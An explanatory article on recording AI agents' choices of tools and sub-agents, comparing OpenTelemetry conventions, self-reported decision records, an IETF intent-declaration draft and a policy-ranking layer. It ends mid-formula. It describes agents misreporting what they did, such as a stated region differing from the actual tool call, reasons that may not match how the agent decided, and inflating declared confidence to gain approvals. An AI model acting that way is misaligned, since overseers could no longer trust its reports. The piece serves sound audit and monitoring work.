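# Why AI agents' choices of tools and sub-agents are opaque, and whether the options they considered can be recorded

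## How an agent chooses a tool or a sub-agent, and what its logs leave out

An AI agent is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop. The model generates an action, the software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model generates the next action. Most actions are tool calls, which are structured outputs that name a tool (such as a web search, a calendar or a payment service) and supply the arguments it needs. Some hand work to another agent. One task can involve dozens of choices about which tool or agent to use, and the people who run the agent usually keep a log of what it did.

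An agent's log normally records the tool it called, but rarely the tools it could have called instead, and even more rarely the reason for its choice. People don't mind this for much everyday work, but it matters when an agent sends a confidential file through the wrong service and someone has to work out whether the agent passed over a better option or never had one. Several proposals for what to record instead differ partly because people mean different things when they ask which options an agent "considered". The differences are easier to see by following a single choice from start to finish.

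### From the catalogue to the call

An agent chooses among the tools that its harness, the software around the model, can run. The harness holds a definition of each tool, with its name, a short description in plain language and a schema of its parameters. Many definitions come from servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which a service can offer its tools to any agent. The definition and the server's name make up the tool's metadata, which is all the model has to go on at the outset. The model can't consider the service's price or where it stores data unless that information is in the description or elsewhere in the input.

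Catalogues get large. Dayioglu and Aygen Dodd (2026), in *Tracing the Agent's Mind*, a conference talk on monitoring agents, used a catalogue of 73 tools on ten MCP servers, for IT operations alone. Since every definition takes up room in the model's input, many harnesses cut the catalogue down first. Fixed rules can remove tools that the user has no right to use. A search stage can then turn the request and each tool description into vectors of numbers, q and d, and score each pair by the cosine of the angle between them:

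s(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

The harness includes only the k highest-scoring tools in the model's input, however suitable the others may be.

The remaining tools form the candidate set. The harness writes their definitions into the input one after another. Experiments with repeated choices have found that both the order and the wording of these definitions can affect the choice.

Then the model generates the call. It produces text in tokens (words or fragments of words), and for each next token it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A tool's name may take several tokens, so the probability that the model produces a given name is a product:

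p(name) = p(t₁ | x) · p(t₂ | x, t₁) · …

Here x is everything in the input so far, including the definitions, and t₁, t₂ and so on are the tokens of the name. The software usually draws each token at random from these probabilities, so the same request can lead to a different tool on another run. Many models first generate a passage of reasoning, the chain of thought, which then becomes part of x. Others generate the call directly. Neither process includes a separate step in which a program lists the candidates, compares them and records the result.

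The model's output is still only text. The harness parses it and checks whether the agent may make this call, sometimes by asking a person. If the call isn't allowed, the harness typically returns the refusal to the model as a result and the model tries something else, so the tool that finally runs may have been the agent's second choice. If the call is allowed, the harness executes it, appends the result to the input, and runs the model again.

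Delegation, meaning handing a task to another agent, often works the same way. A developer wraps the second agent as a tool, with a name, a description ("writes financial reports") and a parameter that holds the instructions. An orchestrator, an agent that divides up a task and assigns the parts, then picks a sub-agent as it would any other tool, from a line or two of description. In some systems, ordinary code fixes the hand-over, so the model has no choice to make. Unlike a simple tool such as a calculator, a sub-agent runs its own loop, with its own catalogue of tools and perhaps its own sub-agents. It may return only the finished text, so one line in the first agent's log can stand for many further choices.

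### An office agent and a quarterly report

Suppose an office agent is told to prepare the quarterly report and email it to the board. Its harness has a catalogue of 60 tools, and the search stage passes 12 of them to the model. Three of the 12 are email tools that do nearly the same thing, and two are sub-agents that can draft the report. The other seven, such as calendar and file search, don't matter here.

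| Option | Description that the model sees | Facts outside the description |
|---|---|---|
| `send_email`, on the server `office-mail` | "Send an email from the user's work account. Supports attachments." | Runs on the company's own mail server and files a copy in its archive |
| `mail_send`, on the server `workspace` | "Send a message with attachments from the user's work account." | Runs on a rented office suite; files no copy in the archive |
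| `email_send`, on the server `quickpost` | "Reliable email delivery with attachments. Recommended for reports." | Belongs to an outside delivery firm, which stores attachments for 30 days |
| `report_drafter`, a sub-agent | "Drafts business reports from spreadsheets." | Runs inside the company's own software |
| `finance_writer`, a sub-agent | "Expert agent for quarterly and annual financial reports." | Another company runs it, on its own machines |

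The agent delegates the drafting to `finance_writer` and uses `email_send` to get the report to the board on time. A week later, the company's security officer notices that unpublished figures passed through two outside firms, and opens the trace, the time-ordered log of the run.

The trace below follows the layout for a coding assistant in OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*. It has one entry for the agent's whole run and, beneath it, an entry for each model call and each tool execution. Under the default settings assumed here, the log includes names, durations and token counts but not prompts or tool arguments.

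| Entry | What the trace holds | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent office_agent` | Agent's name, 52 seconds | The instruction; the catalogue of 60; the 48 tools that the search stage dropped |
| `chat` | Model's name; 4,100 input tokens; 690 output tokens, 610 of them reasoning; stopped for a tool call | The 12 definitions and their order; the reasoning; `report_drafter` |
| `invoke_agent finance_writer` | Sub-agent's name and description, 31 seconds | The instructions it received; every tool and agent it used |
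| `chat` | 6,300 input tokens; 240 output tokens, 180 of them reasoning; stopped for a tool call | `send_email` and `mail_send`; the reasoning |
| `execute_tool email_send` | Tool's name and description, 1 second, no error | Recipients and attachment; whether a rule or a person permitted the call |
| `chat` | 35 output tokens; stopped normally | The closing message |

The officer can see that `email_send` ran and can read its description, which says it is suited to reports, but not that two other tools would have done the job. The trace is equally consistent with an agent that had only `email_send` and one that had all three tools and generated the name of the one with the most favorable description.

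### What OpenTelemetry's conventions record

The entry names in that trace come from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software records its own operation. Its semantic conventions are agreed names for the fields in those records, so that tools from different makers can read the same log. The conventions for generative AI are the closest thing to a common format for agent traces, so their gaps are worth examining.

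OpenTelemetry's generative-AI conventions are also still in development. *Moved*, a short OpenTelemetry notice, directs readers to a separate repository for them. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, an article on the website of the software vendor TrueFoundry, dates the move to June 2026 and reports that, as of 21 August, the new repository still labelled the conventions "Development" and had no official release. The newest version is therefore a draft, and its fields may change or new ones may be added.

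For a tool call, the April 2026 text of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* (a span is one timed entry in a trace) requires only the type of operation, plus an error type if the call failed. It recommends the tool's name and, where available, its description, type and an identifier for the call. The log omits arguments and results unless somebody turns them on. For delegation, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* provides an entry with the sub-agent's name, identifier, description and version, and distinguishes an agent in the same process from a remote one. The entry has no field for the other agents that could have been given the work.

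The field `gen_ai.tool.definitions` can hold the candidate set, which is the list of tools available to the agent or model. In the April text the field is opt-in, and OpenTelemetry recommends against filling it in by default because the list can be long. The later attribute list, OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, applies that advice only to the optional properties of each definition. This change would put the names of the alternatives in more logs, but if descriptions count as optional, it would still leave out the text that the model's choice most depends on.

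Several other fields look as though they might hold rejected options or reasons, and on inspection they don't:

- `gen_ai.request.choice.count` is the number of alternative completions that the application asked the model for. With a count of three, the output might contain three different tool calls, of which the harness runs one, and the log would then hold two real rejected options. That happens only where the application asks for several completions.
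- `gen_ai.response.finish_reasons` gives the reason the model stopped generating, such as having reached the end of a tool call.
- `gen_ai.evaluation.explanation` holds an evaluator's explanation of a score that it gave to some output.
- `gen_ai.retrieval.documents` lists what a search returned, with a relevance score for each item. A developer who treated tool descriptions as documents could use it to log the search stage's shortlist. The conventions intend it for documents, and it would leave out whatever fell below the cut-off.

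The attribute list has no field for an option the agent passed over or for its reason for choosing another. According to Wang, the draft repository does have an operation called "plan", so a trace can show that a planning step took place, but he states that such entries "do not expose a model's private reasoning".

In the programme abstract for their talk at Observability Summit North America (2026), Dayioglu and Aygen Dodd complain that the conventions capture token counts and delays but not why an agent selected a specific tool. The fields they propose would add a confidence figure for each tool call, the permissions that the agent requested and received, and the tool expected under a predefined baseline. The last field names an alternative, but that alternative comes from the baseline's author and carries no information about what happened in the model. The slides also give no method for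 computing the confidence figure. Another set of conference slides, *Observability for Agentic AI*, comes closer to the security officer's question and suggests attaching the full reasoning text and the "alternatives considered" to each entry. These are easy to attach, but something must first produce the list of alternatives.

TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* points out that the conventions also have no attribute for whether a policy permitted a tool call or a person approved it, and argues that they suit developers hunting for bugs better than auditors. Kube Agentic Networking's *0033 Observability*, a proposal from a group within the Kubernetes project, would add an allow-or-deny field. Audit formats drafted at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, go further in the same direction. An allow-or-deny field would show the officer whether `email_send`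 was permitted, but it would not identify the two tools that didn't run.

### Why the information is missing

The gaps in the officer's trace have three different causes, and they call for different remedies.

Some of the missing information was available to the software but never logged. The harness had the list of 12 tools in memory when it built the model's input, the search stage had computed 60 scores, and the permission check had applied a rule. A developer could save each of these with a few lines of code, but there are practical reasons not to. OpenTelemetry advises against capturing prompts and outputs by default because they are bulky and likely to contain personal data, and a log of everything an office agent reads would itself be a security risk.

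Other information exists as text that only the model's provider may hold. The trace shows that the model generated 610 tokens of reasoning before it called `finance_writer`, and the conventions have a field for that count, but the company may never have received the text. When OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it showed users a summary and withheld the raw chain of thought, giving competitive advantage as one of its reasons. Its programming interface has since offered developers the reasoning in encrypted form, which they can store and send back with the next request but cannot read. Anthropic returned the full text for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, then moved to summaries with the Claude 4 models that May. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can record all the reasoning text, because it passes through software the company controls.

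Remote agents raise the same difficulty by design. The Agent2Agent protocol, which Google published in April 2025 and later passed to the Linux Foundation, lets agents from different makers give each other work. An agent advertises itself with an Agent Card, a file that lists its name, description and skills. The caller sends a task and receives status updates and finished work. One of the specification's guiding principles is opaque execution, which means that agents cooperate on the basis of the skills they declare, without having to share their internal reasoning, their plans or how their tools work. A firm that sells a drafting agent has reason to want this, because it has trade secrets and other customers' data to protect. The protocol does not forbid `finance_writer` from reporting which tools it used, but the office agent's owner cannot get that information by improving its own logging.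 It would need a contract with the other firm, or a different supplier.

Some of what the officer wants existed only as numbers inside the model. The model computes the first token of `email_send` through many arithmetic operations on hidden states, the vectors of numbers that pass from layer to layer. If the descriptions of `send_email` and `mail_send` affected the outcome, they did so by slightly changing thousands of these numbers. Nothing in that computation is labelled "rejected" or explains the result in words. A written chain of thought helps if it discusses the three tools, but it may not mention them, and any reason it gives may differ from what produced the choice. Whoever runs the model can store the hidden states, but the stored numbers don't by themselves explain the choice.

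### What "considered" can mean

For these reasons, logging the options an agent considered is harder than it sounds. The word "considered" refers to three different facts about an option.

Options that were present in the candidate set are easy to record, because the harness assembles that set before every model call and can simply save the list. The main practical objection is the size of the logs, but this is a modest problem because the harness can save each definition once and afterwards log only a short fingerprint of it. The record has to include the order and exact wording that reached the model, since a vendor may later rewrite a description. It should also include the tools that the search stage dropped, so that a reader can distinguish them from tools that were never available to the search.

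Some component may have scored an option. The search stage gave `finance_writer` and `report_drafter` each a similarity score, and a developer can log both. Such scores measure only that component's work. In the example, they decided which tools entered the model's input and then played no further role, since the model never saw them. The model's token probabilities are a borderline case. Some providers return a few of them, and they could show that `email_send` narrowly beat `send_email`, but not why. If the model has already settled on a tool in its chain of thought, the probability of that tool's name may be close to 1 by the time the call begins, even if the model nearly chose another tool.

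Finally, the model may have weighed an option. This is usually what people want to know, but it is not clear that the question always has a definite answer. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the computation for each new token can draw on every earlier token in the input. In that thin sense, all 12 definitions fed into the choice of `email_send`, even the calendar's, though the calendar was not a real option for emailing the board. A more useful test of whether the model weighed `mail_send` is whether removing it or rewording its description would have changed how often the agent picked `email_send`. A log can't show this because it records only what happened, not what would have happened under other conditions. Finding out requires further runs with altered inputs or an examination of the model's hidden states. The agent can also be asked to list the options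 it weighed, but the log can store that list only as the agent's own account.

Suppose the office agent's trace had contained the line "options considered: `send_email`, `mail_send`, `email_send`". The line would have listed the candidate tools correctly, and the officer would have seen at once that the company's own mail server had been available. But the list would be just as correct if the agent had chosen a tool only because its description contained the word "Recommended", and the other two tools had made no difference.

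## The case for having the agent write down its options and reasons before it acts

A decision record would have given the security officer more information. In it, the agent lists its options, the one it picked, the criteria it used and its reasons for rejecting the rest, all at the moment it chooses. People who favour these records argue that only the model processed the instruction, the tool descriptions and the earlier results together. The harness has a list of the 12 tools it passed to the model but doesn't relate them to the instruction, and the officer looks at the case a week later. If anything can report how the instruction, descriptions and results affected the choice, it is the model, and the best time to ask is when it chooses.

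Saved reasoning can help explain an agent's choice later. In *The Reasoning Revolution*, Kurt Seifried (2025) of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, recalls being asked why he had created an entry in the organisation's Airtable, an online database, two months earlier. He couldn't remember it. Airtable's audit log showed that the entry came in through an access token he had set up for AI tools, so he searched his saved AI conversations for the entry's text. He found his own request, which asked for a project in "CINO Research", and the reasoning of the model, Claude. It had found a different database, the Research Initiative Tracker, noted that it had tables for initiatives and proposals, and concluded that this was the right place. Seifried says the analysis took 15 minutes, compared with hours for the usual investigation.

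That is one anecdote, and Seifried could find the passage only because he had a phrase to search for. A company with hundreds of agent runs a day has different questions, such as how often its agents pick an outside service when an internal one would do. These are hard to answer from free text, because the same reason can be worded in a hundred ways or left out. If the agent filled in a fixed set of fields at every step, the company could count and compare the entries.

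### The Agent Execution Record

Vispute and Kadam (2026), both at Oracle Cloud Infrastructure, define such a set of fields in detail in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*. Their Agent Execution Record is for agents that investigate technical faults unsupervised. They want to measure how often an agent changes its plan after the first step, or how often a human expert disagrees with it when it reports a confidence below 0.7. They argue that nobody can reliably work this out afterwards from saved state.

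For each step k, the record holds four things:

R_k = (I_k, O_k, N_k, P_k)

I is the intent, or why the agent chose this action. O is the observation, or what the agent concluded from the result. N is the inference, or how that conclusion changes the agent's strategy. P is the version of the plan that the step belongs to. Separate files hold the plans, the final verdict, and an "envelope" that identifies the agent, its model and the event that triggered it.

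The envelope also contains a delegation chain. In Vispute and Kadam's example, it runs from an automatic incident trigger, through the team responsible for the payments service, to the agent, and it limits the agent to reading that service's monitoring data. The chain shows who gave the agent its authority, but not which sub-agents the agent could have given work to. Vispute and Kadam leave for later work the question of records that span several agents.

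In their example, an agent investigates a ticket about failed connections to a payments database that runs on a cluster of three machines. Its first plan is to check the name service (which turns the database's name into network addresses), the listeners (the programs that accept connections on each machine), the network, and recent changes. It looks up the name, gets three addresses and records that it has ruled out the name service. It then finds no listener running on the third machine. It infers that this explains the failed connections but not why the listener stopped, so it writes a second plan, with a pointer to the step that prompted the change. After two more steps, it concludes that the third machine ran out of memory.

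The record's only field for rejected options, `alternatives_rejected`, is in the verdict and lists diagnoses. No field lists the tools the agent could have called at a given step. The first plan includes a network check and a review of recent changes that the second omits, so a reader can tell that the agent planned these actions and then dropped them. Tools it never planned to use don't appear anywhere.

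Vispute and Kadam deliberately log the documents that entered the model's input, not those the agent could have looked up. The same rule for tools would record the 12 definitions that the office agent's model received, but not the 48 that the search stage dropped.

The example also contains a bad reason in a well-formed record, apparently by accident. The agent rejects the hypothesis of a network partition, a fault that cuts some machines off from others, giving the reason "All nodes reachable" and citing the first step as evidence. But that step only looked up a name, and a name service will return the address of a machine that is switched off. The agent's four steps don't include the network check from the first plan. Still, the schema's pointer to step one makes the weak inference easy to find.

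The fields also make possible a technique called mock replay, in which a developer reruns an old investigation with a new model or prompt, supplies the recorded tool results, and compares the conclusions step by step. This suits diagnosis better than tool choice, because the record has no result to supply if the new model calls a tool that the old one didn't.

Nobody has yet shown how well this works. Vispute and Kadam describe a preliminary deployment on one production agent and call empirical validation "ongoing work". They plan to have experts rate the stated intent at 50 randomly chosen steps, and to test whether experts agree more when the agent reports higher confidence. The only figures they give are for storage. A stylised ten-step investigation takes up roughly 25 to 130 kilobytes as an Agent Execution Record, and about 560 kilobytes as a series of snapshots of the agent's state.

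### Checking the agent's account against its actions

Vispute and Kadam concede that because the agent fills in its own reasoning fields, it may write a coherent story that doesn't match how it decided, or plausible text with no substance. They reply that doctors' case notes and written legal opinions are also self-reports, and people still rely on them for audit. The comparison isn't very close, because a hospital can question a doctor about a note and discipline one who falsifies it. Their better reply is a mechanism that checks part of the record against evidence the agent doesn't control.

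The mechanism has three independent loggers. A small program sits between the agent and each MCP server that runs alongside it, and copies every request and reply to a file. A hook in the command shell logs each command just before it runs. A background process monitors the agent's working folders and records every file the agent creates, changes or deletes. The agent can read these logs but can't alter them.

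After the run, a script compares the agent's record with the logs. It checks for calls that the agent made but didn't record, calls that it recorded but never made, wrong tool names, and inputs that differ from those it sent. The script then writes a fidelity score between 0 and 1 into the record, so the agent doesn't grade itself. The score's components are tool-call coverage, shell-command coverage, the tool-name match rate, and the rates of fabricated and hidden calls. Vispute and Kadam give no formula for combining them.

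In their own deployment, an agent reported that it was searching the Montreal region, but its tool call had the region set to Ashburn. Only a comparison of inputs exposes an error like this, because the call appears in both logs under the right tool name. The listed components of the score don't include a rate for mismatched inputs, so readers also need the list of mismatches.

A high score means that the agent did what it reported doing, but not that it had the reasons it reported, as Vispute and Kadam make clear. They suggest a partial test of intent. If an agent writes that it means to rule out a name-service fault, for example, the logs will show whether it ran a name lookup. An agent that fails this test didn't act on its stated intent, but passing doesn't confirm that intent, because many others would be compatible with the same action.

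Suppose the office agent writes that it used `email_send` for reliable delivery, and the loggers record that it called `email_send` with the right attachment. The score would be perfect even if the agent had chosen the tool because of the word "Recommended". The score could also be perfect in the database example, since the agent did run the lookup that it cited as evidence about the network. For a remote sub-agent such as `finance_writer`, even most actions would go unrecorded, because the loggers could capture at most what the office agent sent and what came back.

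### Declaring the intent first

Each step in the Agent Execution Record holds both the agent's intent and the tool's output, and the accompanying software library logs the whole step with one function. The design doesn't require the agent to commit to an intent before it has the result. *The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) does require this. It is an Internet-Draft, which is a proposal for discussion at the IETF and not a standard. The latest version dates from 30 June and expires at the end of December.

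Under Sato's scheme the agent can't act directly. It sends a request to a separate enforcement component, and the request has to include a declaration. In its standard form the declaration has these parts:

- the goal, in up to 500 characters
- the basis for the action, which is one of six types (a fixed rule, an inference, an instruction, an attempt to reduce uncertainty, the next stage of a mission, or a retry) plus up to 1,000 characters of description
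- a confidence between 0 and 1
- whether a human should decide instead.

The component rejects a request that has no declaration. Otherwise it signs the declaration and writes it to a log that the agent can't edit. It then checks the action against its access policy and lets it run if the policy allows it. Afterwards it compares the names of the declared and executed actions and logs any mismatch.

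If the office agent declares "reliable delivery" as its basis before acting and the figures later leak, neither the agent nor its owner can replace that reason with a better one. Sato claims that fabricating an intent afterwards becomes "structurally impossible" in a conforming system, which is right about when the text was written. But the agent sends the declaration in the same request as the action it explains, so the model may have already settled on the action and then generated grounds for it. Sato's security section, headed "IDP as Declaration, Not Proof", allows that a compromised agent may misstate its reasoning. The automatic comparison can't catch that, because it compares one action with another and doesn't check the stated basis.

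The agent's declarations can also affect what it is allowed to do. In the version of 10 June, Sato gives a sample policy that lets an agent close a booking only if it declares a confidence of at least 0.8. An agent could therefore get more actions approved by declaring more confidence. Sato lists this as an attack, and has the component issue a warning when more than 40 per cent of an agent's high-confidence declarations end in a refusal or a referral to a human. This check compares confidence with permission, which is a poor measure of whether the choice was good. If the policy allowed `email_send`, a declared confidence of 0.95 would raise no warning, even if `email_send` was the wrong choice.

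The June 10 version criticizes current systems for not capturing why an agent selected an action "over alternatives", yet neither version has a field for the alternatives. The enforcement component has a list of the actions open to the agent and can send it to the agent after a refusal, but the log entry for the refusal doesn't include the list.

*LIP-4D* (Ovidi, 2026), a newer draft, adds an exchange in which the agent submits its purpose, rationale and evidence, and the enforcement component can demand more evidence before it grants a short-lived permission. This would let software challenge a poorly supported reason, though the agent would also write the answer.

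### Asking for a reason inside the tool call

Developers can collect reasons without a new protocol by having the harness add a parameter to a tool's schema where the model writes why it is making the call.

Spring AI, a framework for building AI applications in Java, can ask a model to give its reasons when it calls a tool. As Tzolov (2025) describes in *Explainable AI Agents*, the harness adds fields to a tool's definition before sending it to the model. These include `innerThought`, for step-by-step reasoning about why the model is calling the tool, and `confidence`, which can be low, medium or high. In his example, a user asks what to wear in Amsterdam, and the model calls the weather tool with the location "Amsterdam" and an `innerThought` saying roughly that it needs the weather to suggest clothes. The harness logs the extra fields and strips them out, so the weather tool receives only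 the location. Because the tool itself doesn't change, the method also works for other people's tools. ToolRegistry, another library, does much the same with a single field, `toolcall_reason`, which the model may leave out.

One of Tzolov's sample schemas has an optional entry for the question "What alternative approaches did you consider?", which is close to a field for rejected options. The model can write anything there, including approaches that no available tool supports, but a harness could check the answer against the list of tools it gave the model. In Spring AI, the framework assembles that list (Spring, 2026).

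However, a tool call usually begins with the tool's name, followed by the arguments. The model therefore generates `innerThought` after it has named the tool and, in Tzolov's example, after it has filled in the location too. The reason exists before the tool runs but not before the model makes its choice, unless the model worked it out earlier in a chain of thought.

A developer can get the reason sooner by instructing the model to write a short block of reasoning before each tool call. Baeldung, a tutorial site for Java developers, compares this approach with Spring AI's method. In Baeldung's version, the block still names the tool first, followed by lines for why the model needs it, its "Advantage over alternatives" and a confidence figure. This works with almost any model or framework, but the model may not follow the instruction, whereas a schema can make the field compulsory.

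Baeldung's sample run shows what such reasons look like. The task is to find parking for a meeting in Manhattan, and the model has three tools, for street parking, metered parking and a garage reservation. It calls the first two and gives a sensible reason for each: street parking is free but uncertain, and metered parking is a compromise with a time limit. The reasons leave out the model's instruction to call at least two tools, which must be a large part of why it made two calls. They also leave out the garage tool.

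Tzolov warns that too many extra fields use up tokens and can confuse the model, and they may also change which tool it picks.

*agent-decision-log*, a small Rust library, suits a developer who wants only the bare record. Each entry takes a list of options, the chosen one, a reason and some context, and the developer can add the outcome later. The example in its documentation has the options `search_web` and `ask_user`, the choice `search_web`, and the reason "Query is specific enough to search without clarification." It is the only design described here that makes the options a basic part of every entry, but the list is whatever the calling code passes in. A second example gives the reason "a is cheaper", though the entry contains no price.

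The same approach suits delegation, since a hand-over is often a tool call. OpenAI's *Handoffs*, part of the documentation for its agent software, shows an agent passing a customer to a refund agent with the reason `duplicate_charge` and the priority `high`, which the application can log before the refund agent takes over. The equivalent tool in Docker's agent software takes only the receiving agent's name, so the call has no place for a reason. AG2's *Handoff* shows ordinary code, rather than a model, picking the specialist and attaching a reason such as "routed by load". The developer can read the criterion in that code, so asking a model to explain it would only add a chance of error.

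### Which criteria the agent can know

OpenAI advises developers to use the reason field for what the model decides during the hand-over, and to store separately any information the application already has. The same division is useful for decision records in general. Someone reviewing a choice of tool might want to know about seven criteria, but the model is well placed to report on only one.

| Criterion | What the model can know | What the harness or its owner can know |
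|---|---|---|
| Fit to the task | The instruction, the earlier results and the tool descriptions | Similarity scores from the search stage, a rough substitute |
| Cost | A price, if the input contains one | Price lists, tokens used, the remaining budget |
| Latency | Delays earlier in the run, if the harness reports them | Measured times over many runs |
| Permissions | Stated limits and any refusals so far | The access rules themselves |
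| Data location | Whatever the description mentions | Hosting records and contracts, if somebody has entered them |
| Past reliability | Errors earlier in the run | Error rates over many runs |
| Trust in the provider | The server's name and the provider's description of its own tool | The company's list of approved suppliers |

For everything below the first row, the model depends on what the harness puts into its input. If the model writes "cheapest option" when the input contained no prices, the claim is a guess, and a reviewer can see this from the saved input. Sato applies this principle to one figure, the number of earlier refusals under the policy. The enforcement component must take that number from its own log, not from the agent.

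The harness can make a record more informative by adding the price and location of every tool, but a fact that never reached the model can't have been one of its reasons. A good record would therefore keep the facts about each option separate from the agent's reasons for choosing.

### The email choice as a decision record

Such a record of the office agent's choice might look like this. The fields come from the designs above, but the entries are invented.

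| Field | Entry | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Version 1: get the report drafted, then email it to the board | Agent |
| Intent | Send the finished report to the board as an attachment | Agent |
| Candidate set | 12 tools, in the order the model received them; 48 others dropped by the search stage | Harness |
| Options weighed | `send_email`, `mail_send`, `email_send` | Agent |
| Choice | `email_send` | Agent; the harness confirms it from the call |
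| Reason | "Reliable delivery, and recommended for reports" | Agent |
| Grounds for rejecting the others | "Both can send attachments, but neither is specifically for reports" | Agent |
| Confidence | 0.9 | Agent |
| Permission | Allowed under the rule for email to board members | Harness |
| Past reliability | No failed deliveries last month by any of the three | Harness, from earlier logs |
| Data location | `send_email`: company server; `mail_send`: rented office suite; `email_send`: outside firm, which keeps attachments for 30 days | Harness, from a register that the company maintains |
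| Check after the call | Tool, recipients and attachment match the independent log | Reconciliation script |

The officer can see that the company's own mail server was available. The officer can also tell from the reliability figures that the other two tools were just as reliable as `email_send`, so "reliable delivery" was no reason to prefer it. The rest of the agent's explanation is a recommendation that the delivery firm wrote about itself. This doesn't prove that the recommendation swayed the model, but the officer can now test whether it did.

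The officer can also search every other run for cases in which an agent picked an outside service when an internal one was in the candidate set. If "recommended for reports" appears in hundreds of them, the company has a good reason to rewrite the description or remove the tool, without first establishing what happened inside the model in one particular run. Being able to search across runs is probably the best argument for a fixed schema, and it holds even if any single entry is open to a fair amount of doubt.

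The entry for `finance_writer` would contain less. It could include the agent's reason for choosing that sub-agent, perhaps that it wanted an expert in quarterly reports, and the harness's note of who runs the sub-agent, but not the tools it used.

The agent did not list data location among its reasons in either entry. None of the descriptions mentioned where the data would go, so the officer shouldn't conclude that the model considered confidentiality and dismissed it. The company had that information in its register, but having the agent fill in a longer form would not have given it to the model.

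## The case for moving the choice into a separate component that ranks the options

A company could also stop leaving the choice to the model. Ordinary software can list the tools that would do the job, remove any that break a rule, score the rest and pick the one with the highest score. People who favour this design argue that it solves the problem of recording the choice, because the list, the removals and the scores are the steps by which the software chose. A developer who saves them has the actual grounds for the choice and doesn't need a model's account of it.

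### From a request to a plan in Brain API

*Brain API* (Chernov, 2026) works out this design in detail. A request arrives as an "intent", which states a goal without the steps, such as "Prepare a regulatory report for dataset D." A "capability" is anything that could help meet the goal, whether a service, a batch job, a tool or another agent. Each capability has a registered description of what it does, what it costs, how far the company trusts it and where it keeps data.

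A decision layer takes the intent through five stages before anything runs:

1. It collects every capability, or combination of capabilities, whose description fits the intent. Chernov makes this stage deliberately permissive.
2. It removes candidates that violate a mandatory policy. A policy can also attach a condition to a candidate, such as approval by a person.
3. It takes account of current circumstances. A heavy load or an ongoing incident can rule out more candidates, and results from earlier runs can feed into the ranking.
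4. It scores the remaining candidates on criteria such as cost, latency and reliability, and picks the highest.
5. It turns the pick into steps that other software can execute, including any approvals.

If C is the set of candidates, F_P removes whatever breaks the policies P, and s is the scoring function, the choice in the simplest case is

c* = the c in F_P(C) with the highest s(c, Γ)

where Γ stands for the current circumstances. Chernov requires that the scoring function see only candidates that passed the policies, so a very cheap tool can't outscore a rule. If no candidate passes, the layer has to report that it can't satisfy the intent. It may not settle for the least bad option.

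In the regulatory-report example, the data come from the European Union, and the first stage finds four ways to summarise them. A rule on data location removes a service hosted in the United States, and a rule on personal data removes a cheap cloud model. The layer ranks the remaining two options, the dataset's own summarising function and a job on the company's machines, by cost, latency and trust. Chernov doesn't say which ranks first.

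The layer then saves a decision artifact, a permanent record of the intent, the policy versions, the circumstances at the time, the candidates before and after filtering, the selected plan, the rejected alternatives with the reason for each rejection, and the scores behind the final pick. The Agent Execution Record had a field for rejected diagnoses but none for rejected tools. The decision artifact has an entry for every rejected tool, and the software that rejected the tool writes the reason.

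Chernov's prototype, about 1,600 lines of code, doesn't yet save all of this. The one record that Chernov prints in full includes the candidates, the rejected alternative and a rationale, but omits the plan's steps and the circumstances. It gives the intent only as an identifier and the policy's version only inside an error message. The rationale gives the winner's name and a score of 2.00, with no breakdown by criterion.

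### What Chernov tested

Chernov tested the prototype on policies written by other people. The main source was the Gatekeeper library, a set of 49 policies for Kubernetes, which runs software across many machines. Each policy determines whether Kubernetes should admit a proposed object, and the library's tests include the correct verdicts for sample objects.

The first finding was that the prototype's rules were too simple. Each rule could only compare one field with one value, which was enough to express 3 of the 49 policies. Real policies tend to cover collections, for instance by requiring every container's image to come from an approved source. After Chernov added rules about "all" and "any" members of a collection, the prototype could express 28 of the 49. The other 21 need counting, arithmetic or general pattern matching.

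The prototype matched the library's verdict on all 42 cases it could encode, 19 of them admissions and 23 denials. An earlier run had matched 37. All five errors involved exemptions, which the rules couldn't yet express, so Chernov extended the rules and ran the cases again. The perfect score therefore comes from rules Chernov had adjusted on the same cases.

A second set of policies, written in the authorisation language Cedar, was harder, and the extended rules covered only 8 of 35 policy conditions. The prototype had also allowed anything not forbidden, whereas Cedar refuses anything that no rule permits. After Chernov corrected this, the prototype matched Cedar on 78 of 81 requests from one example and refused the other three, which Cedar permits.

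Chernov tested the records by posing six questions an auditor might ask and comparing the decision artifact with an admission log. An admission log holds a verdict on one proposed object and an explanation of any refusal.

| Question | Decision artifact | Admission log |
|---|---|---|
| Did the system admit the request? | Yes | Yes |
| Which capability served it? | Yes | No |
| What else did the system consider? | Yes | No |
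| Why did it reject each alternative it rejected? | Yes | Yes |
| Was an acceptable alternative available? | Yes | No |
| Can the auditor derive the decision again from the record? | Yes | No |

The six-to-two result is less impressive than it looks, because Chernov wrote the questions and no auditor took part. Most of the questions the log fails to answer concern a choice among alternatives, which an admission checker never makes. The comparison shows that the artifact contains what it was designed to contain.

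The last question is the most demanding, and Chernov could derive all ten recorded decisions again. The check finds the highest-scoring candidate that passed the policies and compares it with the one the system picked. It would detect a choice that doesn't follow from the recorded scores, but not errors in the scores themselves.

In a further test, the prototype received pairs of objects, one that complied with a policy and one that didn't, and picked the compliant one in 20 of 20 trials. The filter alone settled each trial because it left only one candidate. Chernov acknowledges that the experiments didn't measure candidate generation, the use of current circumstances, ranking, plan synthesis or how long decisions take under load. The evidence therefore supports the part of the design that explains why an option was unacceptable, but nobody has tested the part that would explain why one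 acceptable option beat another, as in a choice among three acceptable email tools.

### Scores from past use

Brain API leaves the scoring function to whoever installs it. *AutoTool* (Jia and Li, 2026) supplies one, although its aim is to save money on model calls, not to improve records. It builds on the observation that agents use tools in habitual sequences. In 322 runs in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments, an agent followed the action `go_to` with `look_around` 88.7 per cent of the time. Software can often predict a step like that without running the model.

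For each tool that has followed the most recent calls in the past, AutoTool computes

score = (1 − α) · frequency + α · context

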